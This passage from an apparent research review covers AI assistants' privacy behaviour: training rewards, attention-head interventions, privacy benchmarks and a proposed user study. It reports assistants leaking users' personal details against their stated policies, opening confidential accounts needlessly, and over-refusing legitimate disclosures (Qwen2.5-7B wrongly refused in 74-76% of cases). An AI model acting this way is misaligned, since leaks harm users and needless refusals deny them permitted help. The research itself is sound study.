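| Judge that reads annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
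| Qwen3-8B, before training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| CI-RL | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| Trained reward model | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| Judge that reads annotations | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |

The reward model trained without omission labels raised omissions to around 60%, as one would expect. The judge given annotations produced the best overall result for all three models, although omissions still rose for both Qwen models. For Qwen3-8B, the judge's advantage over CI-RL was about five scenarios out of 200, which could easily be chance. The AI judges that scored the test were also given human annotations, which may have favoured a reward that worked the same way.

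Even after the best training, about two-thirds of Nemotron's responses leaked or omitted something. GPT-5.5, a much larger model without this training, avoided both errors in 63% of scenarios, and in 71% when the prompt stressed privacy. Nobody has shown whether the same reward would help a model as strong as GPT-5.5.

CI-RL and PrivacyAlign both train a model towards shared norms, which CI-RL takes from lists written by GPT-4 and PrivacyAlign takes from English-speaking survey participants. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that combining many people's preferences into one reward can hide legitimate disagreement. If most annotators would let a dentist have a patient's phone number, training on their judgements could lead an assistant to give a dentist the number of a user who had asked it not to.

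### Models that ignore a user's own policy

Telling a model what a particular user wants doesn't always work either. In *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2026) gave three small models a user's personal details and a policy listing which ones they could share. The strictest of the four policies allowed only the user's name, and another also allowed basic contact details. The models then had to answer requests for a single detail by either giving it or replying with a fixed refusal. They were supposed to refuse if the task didn't need the detail or the policy forbade sharing it.

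The study's headline figure, the "policy ignorance ratio", covers requests that the task would justify but the policy forbids. It is the share of these requests for which the model gave the same kind of reply with and without the policy. The average was 51% for Qwen2.5-7B and 74% for Gemma-3-4B. A model that refused both times counts as ignoring the policy, even though refusing was correct, so these figures are not leak rates. The table shows the two kinds of error separately, before and after the study's fix, REPAIR.

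| Model and policy | Shared when it should refuse | With REPAIR | Refused when it should share | With REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, name only | 35% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, contact details | 41% | 4% | 38% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, name only | 2% | 1% | 74% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contact details | 3% | 2% | 76% | 19% |

Gemma tended to share too much and Qwen to refuse too much, whatever the user wanted. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step under the name-only policy cut its wrongful refusals from 74% to 5% but raised its wrongful disclosures from 2% to 22%.

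While a model writes a reply, REPAIR changes the activity of its attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text. Kim and colleagues first find the heads whose activity best indicates whether the model should share a detail, refuse because the user forbids it, or refuse because the task doesn't need it. For each new request, a vote among those heads determines which case applies. If the result is to refuse, REPAIR replaces their activity with the average recorded during correct refusals. If the result is to share, it nudges their activity away from refusal. The model needs no retraining, but the researchers used 100 labelled examples of each case to set up the method.

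The three models are small and old by current standards, and stronger ones may follow a written policy without such help. The task was also unusually simple. A real instruction may contain a condition like "unless they need it", which can't be reduced to a list of permitted fields. A model that follows preferences more faithfully also isn't always better. *BenchPreS*, a benchmark on preferences stored in an assistant's memory, found that the models that followed them most closely also applied them more often where they didn't belong, in messages to other people. A developer could combine the two approaches by giving a model the same task for users with different instructions and rewarding the response that suits each user.

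### What current tests measure

Four benchmarks cover different points at which an agent can mishandle personal data.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| PrivacyLens | Sends a message or takes another action after reading private material | Sensitive details in the action |
| AgentDAM | Completes tasks on websites using information it has about the user | Disclosing details that the task doesn't need |
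| CIMemories | Writes messages to many recipients from one large memory | Details that reach the wrong recipient, and necessary details it leaves out |
| PrivacySkills | Finds a missing fact before acting | Opening a confidential account when it could ask the user or use a public page |

PrivacyLens found what Lan calls a sharp gap between how models answer questions about privacy and how they behave when carrying out a task, so a model can state a privacy norm and still break it. One plausible reason is that a question about a norm directs the model's attention to the disclosure, while an instruction to write an email directs it to the email. Developers therefore have to test how an assistant behaves during tasks, preferably in working software. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes turning fixed privacy tests into live environments, which revealed substantially higher risks.

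In Tamber and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 leaked sensitive information in 39.8% of PrivacyLens scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51.1%. These rates are probably too high, because the benchmark sometimes treats information as sensitive when the user has asked the agent to send it. In one scenario, a woman wants to email a fertility clinic the details it needs for her consultation. The benchmark labels the dates she is free as sensitive, so a model would score better by ignoring her request.

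*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants that use the same memory for many tasks. It has ten fictional users, with an average of 147 personal details and about 46 tasks each, such as applying for a loan. A detail counts as violated if the model reveals it in any of five attempts at any task where it should not. Completeness is the average share of necessary details that the model includes.

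Small risks add up under this measure, as they would for a real user. If a detail has a 1% chance of leaking in each message, the chance of at least one leak in 40 messages is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about a third. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of details after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts per task, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different details when given the same request again.

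The models also showed a trade-off between privacy and completeness. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate (15%) and the lowest completeness (44%), while Qwen-3 32B had a violation rate of 69% and completeness of 58%. Stricter privacy instructions reduced both GPT-5's violations and its completeness. GPT-5 usually recognised which kind of information was relevant but not which details. For example, it gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts the office needed, along with some it didn't need.

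Tamber and colleagues later measured a violation rate of 2.6% for GPT-5.5, with completeness of 46%. This doesn't show how much models have improved, because the team used a different judge and had to recreate the labels, which GPT-5.5 itself wrote. *It Takes Two* (2026) compares training methods on the same benchmark using a small Qwen model. After 48 tasks, the violation rate was about 26% without privacy training, 21% with CI-RL and under 5% with a form of self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs.

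CIMemories provides little evidence about users who disagree over privacy. GPT-5 labelled each detail while playing three characters, who cared about privacy a lot, somewhat and hardly at all, and Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This makes the violations more clear-cut, but it removes the cases where the user's preference matters most.

*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested which sources an agent reads before it discloses anything. For example, an agent booking a ride from an airport needs to know the arrival terminal. It can ask the user, check a public flight page or open the user's travel account, which also contains passport details. All three give the same answer. Five openly available models used the confidential source in 30% of runs on average. A general instruction to protect privacy reduced this only to 29%, labels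 showing how intrusive each source was reduced it to 23%, and the two together reduced it to 15%.

When the user couldn't answer questions, the average rose from 30% to 45%. The most cautious model, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 10% to 42%, so most of its apparent caution came from asking the user. Asking is a good habit if users don't mind the questions, but PrivacySkills doesn't measure how burdensome they are.

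### A proposed test

None of these benchmarks includes a user who says one thing about privacy and does another. The test proposed here is built mostly from parts of published studies and varies three things about the user.

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| The user's statement | None, a general attitude, or a specific instruction |
| Her behaviour on past forms | Protective or permissive |
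| Refusing on those forms | Easy (one step) or obstructed (four steps) |

These combine into 12 cells. The new task is the same in all of them, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so any consistent difference in the assistant's behaviour comes from the information it has about the user. The dark-pattern tests already cover the separate question of whether an agent can get past a manipulative website.

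The test needs real people, because a designer who invented the users would have to decide what they want when their words and behaviour conflict, and the test is meant to find that out. Participants would first fill in several ordinary forms, with a random half of participants getting the obstructed versions. Everyone would then write both a general statement and an instruction. The assistant would see the statement, the instruction or neither, chosen at random, along with the record of past forms, including how hard it had been to refuse.

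Researchers can't randomly assign people to be protective or permissive, so comparisons between those groups would be less reliable. Protective records from obstructed forms would also be rare. Detecting a difference between 60% approval in one cell and 75% in another takes about 150 people per cell, or 1,800 overall, plus extra to cover dropouts. In Colnago and colleagues' study, most participants failed to return after only three days.

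The researchers would count leaks and omissions separately, as in PrivacyAlign. They would run each booking five times, as in CIMemories, because one good result may be luck. They would also count the assistant's questions, since asking about everything could otherwise earn it a perfect score. Some questions are still worth interrupting the user for, since *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi et al., 2025) found that filling in missing context made models' privacy judgements considerably more accurate.

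A single total would hide these differences. With the same invented harms as before (6 for a leak, 2 for an omission and 1 for a question), an assistant with 5 leaks, 30 omissions and 10 questions per 100 bookings does the same total harm as one with 15 leaks, 5 omissions and no questions. A user hiding from a violent former partner would strongly prefer the first because it leaks less often.

The last measure is the user's own judgement. After the booking, she would learn what the practice does with the information, including the benefits. She would then say whether the result was right and whether the assistant was entitled to decide it without her. She might be glad of the £10 discount and still object that the assistant disobeyed her. Another group would answer without an explanation, because it was unclear in the app-permission study whether the explanations had informed people or merely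 persuaded them. Both groups would answer again several weeks later, after receiving real appointment reminders and sales messages.

### The dentist booking in two cells

In one case, the user has told the assistant not to give businesses her phone number or date of birth unless they need it. She has filled in both on nearly every past form, but skipping them took four steps. In the other, she has said only that she cares about privacy, and she has filled in optional fields just as often, even though the forms had a clear "skip" button beside each one. In both cases, the practice offers £10 off for a phone number.

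| View | Instruction, refusing was obstructed | Attitude, refusing was easy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow what she does | Enter both details | Enter both details |
| Follow what she says | Leave both blank and report the discount | Leave both blank by default |
| Follow what she would want if informed | Give little weight to the record, leave both blank and ask about the discount | Enter the phone number if the privacy notice is reassuring |
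| Follow social norms | Leave both blank | Give the dentist both |

An assistant that enters her phone number in the first cell has disobeyed her, and this counts as a leak if she later says it should have withheld the number. If it leaves the number out and tells her about the discount, it hasn't interrupted her with a question or leaked anything, but this may count as an omission if she later misses a call about a cancellation. In the second cell, leaving the field blank is more likely to annoy her, because she has passed up many easy chances to withhold her number. An assistant that does the same thing in both cells is ignoring something it knows about her. The marketing box doesn't distinguish the four views, because all of them would normally clear it.

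### Results that would favour each view

The first cell could provide the strongest evidence for following users' behaviour. If users with permissive records were glad that the assistant had shared their number despite their instruction and the obstructed forms, and were still glad after weeks of sales messages, their habits would have been the better guide. Approval in the second cell would be much weaker evidence, because three of the four views could lead the assistant to share the number there.

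The case for following users' instructions would be stronger if people wanted them obeyed whatever their records showed. The question about entitlement matters most here, because that case rests mainly on the user's right to decide. If many people liked the discount but said the assistant should have asked first, they would be supporting that right, even though their instruction was a poor guide to how they would react. If most said it should have used its own judgement, obedience would be harder to defend.

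An assistant that follows informed preferences assumes that permissive choices reflect those preferences better when refusing was easy. If so, users with permissive records should approve of sharing more often when the forms made refusing easy than when they made it hard. Their verdicts should also be fairly stable once they know the facts. If their answers changed with the wording of the explanation, or reversed within a few weeks for no apparent reason, they might have no settled preference for the assistant to estimate.

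Social norms would be the best guide if verdicts depended little on a user's statement or record but changed a lot with the setting, such as when a shoe shop rather than a dentist asked for her date of birth. To test what norms add when a disclosure affects other people, the researchers could have the dental practice offer a larger discount for three friends' phone numbers, and ask the friends for a verdict too. The user might approve of that disclosure both immediately and weeks later, while her friends objected both times.
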